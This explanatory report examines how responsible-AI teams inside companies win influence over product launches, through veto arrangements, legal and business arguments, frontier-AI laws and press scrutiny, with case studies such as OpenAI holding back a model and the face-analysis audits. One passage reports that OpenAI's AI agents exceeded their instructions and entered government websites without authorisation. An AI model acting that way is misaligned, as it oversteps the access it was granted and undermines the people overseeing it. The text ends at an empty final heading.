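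The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had a commercial cost. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) noted that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected people to dismiss the announcement as a way of making the model sound impressively powerful, but thought this was unlikely to be the whole story because investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety.

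News reports attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming the person who made it. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone he designates makes all final decisions about deployment. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board may reverse a decision. OpenAI has also said that its leaders will brief a board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, on the safety evaluations for major releases.

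OpenAI was still using this policy in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the policy's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If OpenAI followed the same rules in September, either chief executive Sam Altman or his delegate made the final decision on GPT-6.1. Jain explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't mean she had the power to make it. Formally, the Safety Advisory Group could only advise, and the board could have overruled the executives.

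It is harder to say whether the test results or the executives' own views were decisive. Jain's reasons came from the tests and applied to this particular model. But OpenAI's published rules did not clearly require the company to hold it back, so someone had to judge that GPT-6.1's results were bad enough. The 2025 policy tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. It does not track deception, although a model that seldom deceives people may count as safer under the policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, does cover loss of control, and it rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. However, most of its risk levels for loss of control are still exploratory, and they describe kinds of behaviour without setting a pass mark for honesty.

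The executives also had reasons for caution beyond this model, and without them the same test results might have led to a different decision. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

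The tests probably gave OpenAI a specific reason to hold back GPT-6.1, which executives who were already worried treated as sufficient. This is good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can stop a launch when leadership is willing to listen. It isn't evidence that they have a veto, because nothing on the public record shows that leadership wanted to release the model and gave way. Knowing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, if anything, and how executives first responded to the results would help settle whether they do.

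An earlier incident also led to a delay with conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's training and adding monitoring. A rule based only on the existing tests would not have triggered the pause.

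The GPT-6.1 decision also looks more like a delay in hindsight. OpenAI said it would keep the same underlying model for future versions, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. The case involved the company's most capable model and a risk its leaders were discussing in public. A team that finds stereotyped images or poor medical advice in an ordinary product may have much less chance of stopping a launch.

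### Whether responsible-AI teams should have a veto

A veto could solve several of the problems that interviewees described in 2023. A product team that needs the responsible-AI team's agreement has good reason to consult it early, give it a realistic version of the product to test, and tell it the release date. Product managers would also find it harder to launch a product with a known serious fault.

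Some ethics staff don't want to decide whether a product ships. *Minimum Viable Ethics* cites nine interviewees who saw their main contribution as accurate, usable analysis and thought they lacked the knowledge to make the final trade-offs. An applied scientist who was frustrated by the compromises product teams made for speed still said of leaving the decision to product managers that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done". The scientist considered it similarly important for a model to benefit its users and run at a reasonable cost. The researchers suspect that some interviewees held this view because they knew they didn't own the product, which may be true but doesn't answer their argument.

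A hypothetical example shows each side's concern. Suppose fixing a fault would delay a product by a month, at a cost of $4 million in lost benefits to the company and its customers. Releasing the product without the fix would cause $10 million of harm, of which the company would pay $1 million in refunds and settlements. A product manager who counts only the company's costs will release the product, although delaying it would be better overall. If the total harm were only $2 million, a responsible-AI team judged solely on the harms it prevents would still want the delay, although it would cost twice as much as it saved.

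The case for leaving the decision to product owners depends on whether they answer for the harm. If the manager in the first example had to account for the full $10 million, a veto would be much less necessary. The interviews suggest that companies rarely work this way. Product teams pursue short-term targets, the harms are often diffuse and hard to measure, and because reorganisations are frequent, a manager may have moved to another job before the harm becomes clear. Under those conditions, a product owner gets most of the credit for a launch but answers for little of the harm if it goes wrong.

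The power to delay a launch until an executive decides is probably a better default for a responsible-AI team than a general veto. The executive would be responsible for both the product's revenue and its harms, and would record the reasons for the decision. The executive would still weigh the product's benefits, but the product team could no longer get its way by letting the launch date arrive. An advisory group could block a release by never finishing its work, which OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" is meant to prevent. A deadline of, say, five working days for the executive's decision would reduce that risk without removing the power to delay. This arrangement would achieve little if executives routinely sided with the product team, so the company would also need to track how disputes ended.

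The case for giving the responsible-AI team a veto is stronger when the veto covers only a short list of harms that no commercial benefit could justify, such as generating sexual images of children. The company has already decided how to weigh those harms, so the team would only need to determine whether the product causes them.

Escalation within the company doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the chief executive also gains from a successful launch. Jackson thought that OpenAI had made the right decision on GPT-6.1 but that no private company should be making it. He wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release, partly because competitors might take advantage of any delay. OpenAI's 2025 policy makes some allowance for this pressure by letting the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable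 system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

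## Arguments that move product teams: law, quality and customers

A responsible-AI team that can't delay a launch has to persuade the product team, and a moral argument alone often fails. It usually works better to show that the harm threatens something the product team already has to protect. Suppose the background blur in a video-calling app keeps erasing people with darker skin. The responsible-AI team could call this unfair. It could also point out problems that product managers already plan for: the fault might lead to a discrimination lawsuit, the feature doesn't work properly, and a big corporate customer may refuse to buy the app.

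### Legal risk

Product managers often see the harms of AI as speculative. A law makes those harms more concrete, because a regulator or court may impose a penalty and the company's lawyers can estimate how likely that is. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, 13 of the 26 ethics workers said they took guidance from legal and policy staff and set priorities by regulatory risk. The researchers concluded that this approach was the most effective way to change what product teams did.

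Some companies set up teams for legal reasons. Interviewees described well-resourced groups that documented models to comply with legislation or worked on fairness in ad delivery. An algorithm that shows housing ads mainly to white users may break civil-rights law, so the ethics team doesn't have to convince anyone that the outcome is bad. The paper cites Facebook's settlement with the US Justice Department, in which the company agreed to eliminate an advertising tool that had enabled discrimination.

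A law can help responsible-AI teams persuade product teams even before it takes effect. Interviewees used impending legislation as well as existing rules in their arguments. Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to take advantage of this, because the prospect of regulation can prompt companies to build up their responsible-AI staff.

The legal argument does not help against harms that are legal, and it can draw staff away from working on them. One interviewee had worked on explainability, which helps people understand a system's decisions, until the team shifted its focus to compliance. The interviewee said the team was now doing the right thing for the company, but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

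### Product quality

The quality argument is that a harm is a defect. A chatbot that invents facts is unreliable, and a speech recogniser that fails for some accents doesn't work properly, so fixing either is ordinary engineering. Five interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* deliberately built a business case to win over product teams. Another eight sincerely regarded responsible AI as much the same thing as accuracy or a consistent experience for every user. One product manager gave the hypothetical example of a social media platform whose payments to creators were racially biased, calling this a "big trustbuster for the customer experience" that would threaten the platform's growth.

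One social media company's ethics team had no demographic data, so it couldn't check directly whether the platform worked worse for some groups. It decided to reduce differences between individual users' experiences, expecting that this would also narrow gaps between groups. A product team can accept that goal without discussing race or gender.

Variance in ratings across all users can fall, however, without narrowing the gap between groups. Suppose two users in group A rate the service 60 and 100 out of 100, while two in group B rate it 40 and 80. The group averages are 80 and 60. If each user's rating moves to their group's average, the variance across all four users falls from 500 to 100. That looks like a great improvement, but the gap between the groups is still 20 points.

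Quality arguments also work better for harms that affect many users. Say a speech feature gets 20 per cent of requests wrong for the 1 per cent of users with a particular accent, and 5 per cent wrong for everyone else. If everyone uses it equally often, closing the gap lowers the overall error rate only from 5.15 to 5 per cent. An engineer in the study wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, but the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not "move their top line goals".

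What pleases users is sometimes worse for society. Product leaders and executives at one platform wanted to cut civic and political content across the board to entertain users better. An integrity team had to argue that some of that content was socially valuable, which is not a claim about product quality.

### Customer demand

When a hospital or bank asks for evidence about bias before it signs a contract, the responsible-AI team has a commercial reason for its work. Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that reducing toxic output and invented facts would lead more businesses and consumers to choose their companies' language models. The paper also says that user-experience designers have made a similar argument, presenting people whom a product serves badly as an untapped market.

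But customers may be satisfied with paperwork. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a technology organisation whose governance staff had written detailed templates for assessing harms. One project team filled them in only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings the researchers attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing, and staff consistently prioritised client deadlines over it.

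Customer demand does little to protect people who don't buy the product. A bank, for example, wants a credit model that predicts defaults, and the applicants whom the model wrongly rejects have no contract with the developer. Customers may also want the harmful feature, as the product team expected in the applied scientist's generative-AI dispute.

### Minimum viable ethics

*Minimum Viable Ethics* adapts the term "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release, to describe the narrow set of concerns that ethics staff can pursue when they have to justify their work in the company's terms. These are mainly problems that create legal risk, spoil the product for many users or threaten a public crisis. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix addresses no legal risk in the near or medium term and clearly hurts product results, there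 is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

The concerns that survive are still important because they include discrimination, privacy and invented facts, which can harm a great many people. Ethics staff who use business arguments may care about much more than they say. The paper borrows the term "soft resistance" from research on designers, whose efforts can look radical to colleagues even if they look timid to outsiders.

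Arguing for ethics on business grounds stops working when ethics and profit conflict. A team that has always defended fairness by saying it increases engagement has no argument left when a fairness fix reduces it. And when staff scale back a request before making it, the company has no record of the harms they left out.

The interviews are better evidence of which arguments ethics staff use than of why product teams give in, because many ethics staff had little insight into the final decisions. A product manager who seemed to yield to a legal argument might have been planning the change anyway.

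### Reaching staff who see no problem

These arguments work only on someone who accepts that the product could cause harm. Nahar and colleagues, who observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at the organisation in 2023, found that many data scientists did not. One data scientist, when asked about responsible-AI concerns in a project, immediately said there were none. The researchers suspected that news coverage had led staff to think of AI harm mainly as bias by race or gender, so people whose projects didn't obviously involve either saw nothing to assess.

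They responded by building software that writes "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of a practitioner's own system causing harm. The practitioner describes the system, and a language model lists the people it might affect, including some who are easy to overlook. The model then writes stories about them and revises these to be more surprising, concrete and severe. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. The company then faces an investigation under disability law and millions of dollars in costs, so the story includes a legal argument.

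In the main experiment, 29 practitioners looked for fairness harms in their own projects, using questions from Microsoft's impact-assessment guide. Each completed one task without stories, then a second task, on a different kind of harm, with stories. Some saw sticky stories, and the rest saw plain stories of similar length that the model wrote from a single prompt. The reported averages imply that the groups had 16 and 13 members.

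| Average per participant | Plain-story group | Sticky-story group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Categories of harm found in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who read sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who read plain ones. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as ten times more, which doesn't match its averages.) The sticky-story group also added about four and a half times as many new categories of harm, though that ratio is somewhat misleading because they had found fewer in the first task and so had more left to find. Over both tasks they found an average of 2.19 categories, about 42 per cent more than the other group's 1.54. The effects on time and new categories remained statistically significant after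 the researchers adjusted for first-task results.

One participant who worked on code generation first said that societal harms in the field were very low, and listed none in the first task. After reading sticky stories, the participant called one scenario very implausible but then conceded that a model could work less well on code bases that weren't in English.

Some of the measured effect may come from the procedure. Participants could ask for extra stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five, so part of the additional time was reading. The software also selected stories to cover varied harms, so participants may have taken some new categories from the stories instead of thinking of them independently. The extra time also isn't necessarily useful if the harm is far-fetched. In a separate test, an AI judge rated 89 per cent of sticky stories as relevant, compared with 98 per cent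 of plain ones.

The study didn't measure whether any product became safer. Two months later, nine participants answered a follow-up survey. All six from the sticky-story group described changes, such as stricter data checks, while none of the three from the plain-story group reported a concrete change to a product. People who had made changes may have been more likely to reply. Sticky stories look useful for impact assessments, where staff have to think of possible harms, but they are unlikely to persuade a product manager who understands the harm and wants to launch anyway.

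### What current law gives an internal team

The 2023 interviews took place before the recent American state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). These laws give frontier-safety teams some new arguments but are much less useful to teams that work on ordinary product harms.

| Law | Companies covered | Harms covered | Main provisions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risks | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
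| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risks | Registration, published framework, incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Risks from frontier models | Independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties) | Companies that supply or use listed kinds of system | Risks to health, safety and rights | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | December 2027 and August 2028 |
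| US consumer protection law | Most businesses | Unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission investigations | Already in force |

*California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

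The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. In a dispute about a release, a frontier-safety team can therefore tell an executive that skipping a test promised in the framework would break the law.

SB 53 doesn't cover most product harms. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Unequal credit limits don't qualify, and a chatbot that encouraged 60 users to harm themselves in separate conversations probably wouldn't either. The law doesn't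 apply to a company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model and doesn't train a frontier model itself.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are similarly limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and pass their reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a warning could get past a manager who wants to ignore it. A fairness researcher who finds bias in a hiring tool gets no such channel, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct.

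The California legislature narrowed the bill before passing it, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. According to the legislature's own analysis, amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although some companies rely on contractors for ethics work. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose a promised test would delay a model at a cost of $5 million. Skipping the test would save money even if a $1 million fine were certain, but not if there were a 60 per cent chance of a $10 million fine, which is an expected cost of $6 million. Companies may still comply because their lawyers treat the duty as binding or because they fear bad publicity.

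New York's RAISE Act and California's law require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter, at 72 hours. The reports are exempt from public records law in both states, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

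New York was still hiring people to enforce the law in late 2026. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the Attorney General was setting up an enforcement unit. The oversight office can write further rules, so the duties may become more detailed.

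Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could strengthen an internal team because outsiders would later check whether the company had kept its promises.

The EU AI Act is closer to the everyday work of responsible-AI teams. Its high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions. But in July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. A product team that plans three months ahead has little reason to act on a duty that is a year away. The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps from December 2026, which gives staff who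 work on image generators a much more pressing argument.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already investigate unfair or deceptive practices, whether or not they involve frontier models. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

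Demands like these could make an internal warning more powerful, because an executive who overrules it may later have to explain the decision to a regulator. They could also lead company lawyers to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

Narrower laws may close some of the remaining gaps. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that some American states were considering separate bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

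### Whether vague laws strengthen these teams

The main objection to relying on law is that companies may end up deciding what it means, which legal scholars call legal endogeneity. *Minimum Viable Ethics* explains that this begins with a vague duty or one that only requires a process. Company lawyers and compliance staff choose a way to satisfy it, such as a policy, a form or a review board. Judges first mention these structures in their decisions, then treat them as relevant to whether the company complied, and may finally accept them as compliance, whether or not they reduce the harm.

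Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how employers responded to American discrimination law. Ari Waldman applied it to privacy. The EU's data-protection law, for example, requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. One is the company's "legitimate interests", which the law barely defines, so staff have considerable freedom to argue that whatever the company wants to do qualifies.

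SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because large developers write their own frameworks. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but sets no minimum standard for them. It also penalises these developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives company lawyers a reason to avoid specific promises. For example, a promise to "consider outside testing where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run an outside test before every release. Safety staff may therefore gain most from the law while the company is drafting its framework. Once a specific promise is public, the company must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

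Some researchers defend vague rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. One contributor now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports, so the authors know the subject well but some have a stake in it.

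New York's experience shows that making a law more specific doesn't necessarily make it more demanding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul said the original RAISE bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed her concern by bringing the law closer to California's. Companies now know more clearly what to publish and report, but they still largely decide how much safety to promise.

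A law can strengthen a responsible-AI team within a company and still do little for the people it is meant to protect. In interviews, ethics staff described civil-rights law as one of their best arguments, yet discrimination law was Edelman's original example of empty compliance. Both views can be right, because the staff saw companies hire people and start fairness projects, while Edelman asked whether such structures reduced discrimination.

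The objection is weaker when a law forbids a specific outcome. A company can't comply with a ban on generating fake nude images just by publishing a framework, and outsiders can test whether its product obeys the ban. Rules like this suit harms that regulators already understand. For newer risks from frontier models, disclosure may be the best legislators can do for now, provided someone outside the company can check the claims. Deng and colleagues likewise want regulation to put substantive accountability ahead of procedure. *Minimum Viable Ethics* recommends specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability, especially in sensitive fields.

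Companies could test whether a law has helped their own teams. *Minimum Viable Ethics* suggests counting how often product changes go ahead despite exceeding a bias threshold. If that number fell after a law took effect, while the thresholds and tests stayed the same, the drop would be much better evidence that the law had helped than a longer framework or a larger compliance department.

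## Press coverage and reputation as a source of leverage

Press coverage gives a responsible-AI team leverage because it concerns a failure that has already happened, which colleagues can no longer dismiss as speculative. The team's other arguments, about law, quality or customers, are mostly about preventing something that might happen. After bad coverage, executives see how the failure could harm the company and give the team extra authority, and sometimes extra staff, to deal with it. The authority usually ends when the coverage does, but some of the team's changes stay in the product.

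Twitter's photo previews show how outside criticism and internal work can combine. The company used software to choose which part of a photo to display. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), independent researchers and Twitter's own staff both found that the software favoured white faces. Twitter acknowledged the problem publicly and stopped using the software for most previews.

### Fear of bad press

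*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) investigates what persuaded companies to put more resources into responsible AI. Between July and September 2023, Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, in industries including finance, healthcare, entertainment and manufacturing. Half the interviewees worked at companies with more than 50,000 employees. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. All had at least some insight into how their company set its responsible-AI priorities, and some had control over it. They were therefore closer to those decisions than many of the ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, who knew little about how product teams decided things.

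All 16 interviewees named the fear of bad press as a major motivator. Nearly all also mentioned legal compliance, and 13 mentioned pressure from customers. One said that press coverage makes a lawsuit more likely, and that even a weak case can force a company to hand over embarrassing internal documents. Another said that executives worry about their own reputations as well as the company's.

Six of the 16 interviewees said it also helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". It is harder for a product manager to call a harm far-fetched when a competitor's similar product has just caused it. A few interviewees took their examples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

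*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported harms and contain too many cases from large, English-speaking companies. A responsible-AI team can use a database to show that a failure is possible but not that it is rare, so a product manager who finds no entry for a harm has learned very little about how common it is.

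Good press had much less effect. The only notable example in the interviews was a public ethics award, which one organisation then felt it had to live up to. *Auditing of AI* (2024) suggests, more optimistically, that companies could gain a competitive advantage by publicising the results of AI audits, much as food companies use detailed nutrition labels. The interviews partly support a narrower version of this idea. Seven people said that publicity about companies mistreating or dismissing their responsible-AI teams had given other companies a reason to set themselves apart. But one of the 16 noted that a company doesn't have to do much to look responsible, because nobody agrees on what would be enough.

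Fear of criticism can also discourage responsible-AI work. One interviewee's company was doing such work but was too scared to talk about it publicly or implement anything that would make it visible. It expected more trouble from doing the work imperfectly in public than from appearing to do nothing. A company in this position will probably avoid mitigations that users can see, such as warnings or published test results, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that does nothing. Wang and colleagues want journalists to keep exposing bad practice without punishing sincere attempts that fall short.

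The study is better evidence that fear of bad press can work than of how often it does. The researchers asked about past successes, so they probably heard less about scandals that changed nothing. They also recruited partly through their own networks, and two of the three worked for a company in the responsible-AI business. Still, the participants' unanimity is striking because they disagreed about a lot else, including whether more regulation would help.

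The interviews date from 2023, when one participant already thought responsible AI was becoming less fashionable. Generative AI had made more people aware of the harms, but another participant said it had given the business side even more momentum. Reputation still mattered in 2026, when investors were reacting badly to news about model safety around the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What teams can do in a crisis

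Nine of the 26 interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described having more control over product decisions when an ethics problem threatened the company's reputation or was clearly hurting many people. Executives wanted them to act fast and let them do what they thought necessary. One interviewee said the team could then be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". Handling a crisis well also gave a team a strong case for more investment.

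Some of these periods are predictable. An engineer who worked on information integrity said that product teams were more cooperative during elections and public unrest, when a mistake would attract more attention. The engineer's team built a way to distinguish between types of sensitive content for these periods, and this grew into a broader project on sensitive content. Wang and colleagues cite older organisational research that found a similar pattern, in which sudden outside events, or "jolts", let people introduce changes that had little to do with the events themselves.

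A crisis can also lead to a bad fix. An applied scientist in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described a product team's patch during a public-relations emergency, and predicted that product teams would choose "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten if responsible-AI staff weren't involved. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot insults followers of a particular religion. The product team can stop the insults within hours by blocking the religion's name. But the chatbot will then refuse to help a student with an essay on that religion, and the underlying model will be as biased as before. The same scientist warned that blocking identity terms can harm people by erasing them from a product.

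In a crisis, even responsible-AI staff often build tools too quickly to reuse them elsewhere, so a team has good reason to test its preferred fix before anything goes wrong. Staff already knew about some of the generative-AI faults that later dominated the news. A team with a finished fix can offer it while executives are still paying attention.

Most public failures don't lead to a visible fix. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify what happened after each of 1,060 incidents from a public repository of AI controversies.

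| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---:|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 11% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 4% |

AI companies issued statements in 489 cases and changed a design in only 109. They apologized in some statements, but denied or justified what had happened in others. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to incidents, also includes deliberate delay in acknowledging a known problem.

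Companies probably change more than the figures show, because Xiao and colleagues couldn't see changes that companies kept private. Chatbot failures may also have more serious consequences than other incidents. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language-model applications, found damage to the company's reputation in almost 90 per cent of cases. In about a fifth of those, the consequences were severe, and the company often took the system offline. But a failure that hurts nobody's reputation is unlikely to be reported, so the 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to chatbot failures in general.

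### Measuring the effect of naming companies

The best available measurement of how publicity affects a product comes from face-analysis software. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, classified faces as male or female. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of members of parliament and reported error rates separately for men and women with lighter and darker skin. All three products misclassified women with darker skin far more often than men with lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results privately in December 2017, and the companies' names became public in February 2018.

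*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit hadn't named. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
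|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The named companies' overall accuracy had also improved, so they hadn't reduced these errors by making their products less accurate for other users.

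This doesn't prove that naming the companies caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so they couldn't tell whether those products had also been improving. They also chose these two companies for specific reasons, Amazon after learning that police were using its software and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem without having been named, which makes it a poor example of a company that publicity hadn't reached. With only five companies, one unusually slow or fast engineering team could change the comparison.

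The effect of embarrassment is also hard to separate from the effect of information. The audit told the named companies exactly where their products failed, and a company might have fixed the fault after a private letter alone. The timing suggests that private notice mattered. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results and only two weeks after the *New York Times* covered the audit, so it had probably started work before the story appeared, perhaps because it knew that publication was coming.

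*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) somewhat strengthens the case for an effect. It tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities. By then *Actionable Auditing* had named Amazon too. The gap on gender classification was 0.5 percentage points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. Amazon's earlier gap of 31.4 points isn't directly comparable, because the photographs were different. But Clarifai did badly on the same celebrities, so easier photographs alone can't explain Amazon's result.

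The improvement didn't extend to everything the software did. When the products estimated age, the gap between the best and worst groups was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. They had no earlier figures for age, so the gap could have been larger before. Still, a company trying to make its face analysis work equally well for everyone would have found a 29-point gap.

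Publicity about the accuracy of facial recognition software did not settle the larger question of whether companies should sell it to the police. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon limited or stopped such sales only in June 2020, during mass protests over racial injustice.

These results are old, and the method is harder to apply to generative AI. Gender classification has a right answer, so auditors could give each company one number and repeat the test a year later. A chatbot's failures are more varied, and the company often holds the best evidence about them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the public learns the results of outside audits mostly from developers' own publications, which often give little detail about the methods. A journalist who wants to rank competitors by name has much less evidence to use than Buolamwini and Gebru did.

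### Harms that get little coverage

A chatbot's outrageous answer fits in a screenshot, and anyone can see what is wrong with it. Many serious harms are much harder to report. A person wrongly rejected by a credit model sees only their own refusal and can't tell whether similar applicants got a loan. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can develop over months without any single message that would make a story.

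Harm to a small group can also continue long after people start complaining. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes software in Arkansas that cut home care hours for people with disabilities. A beneficiary asked the state to turn it off, and no official could explain the cuts. The state abandoned the software three years later, after a legal fight and media attention.

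Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business that critics considered harmful. The owners had abandoned 24 of the systems. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and obscure campaigns probably fail more often, so this sample probably overstates how often campaigns succeed. The outcome depended partly on public awareness of the system and how visible the criticism was. Some owners ignored their critics or tried to discredit them.

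Press attention can also distort what a responsible-AI team works on. An interviewee told Wang and colleagues that fairness and privacy got "great traction" because people had heard of them, while effects on workers were "murkier". Even within fairness, companies concentrate on the groups that get press coverage. The face-analysis audits compared men with women and lighter with darker skin. Raji and colleagues note that failures in such software had meanwhile locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, so they couldn't start work.

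Press attention also fades, and a company that expects this can wait for it to pass. Xiao and colleagues found that journalists' investigations rarely brought accountability without help from elsewhere. After ProPublica, a news organisation, exposed problems with a system that McKinsey had built to analyse violence at the Rikers Island jail in New York, the jail kept using it. A responsible-AI team that gained staff because of a scandal may struggle to justify the extra staff a year later, especially if it has done its job well and nothing else has gone wrong. To keep its gains, the team has to make them routine while it still has support, for example by adding a test that runs before every release.

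### Leaks and public resignations

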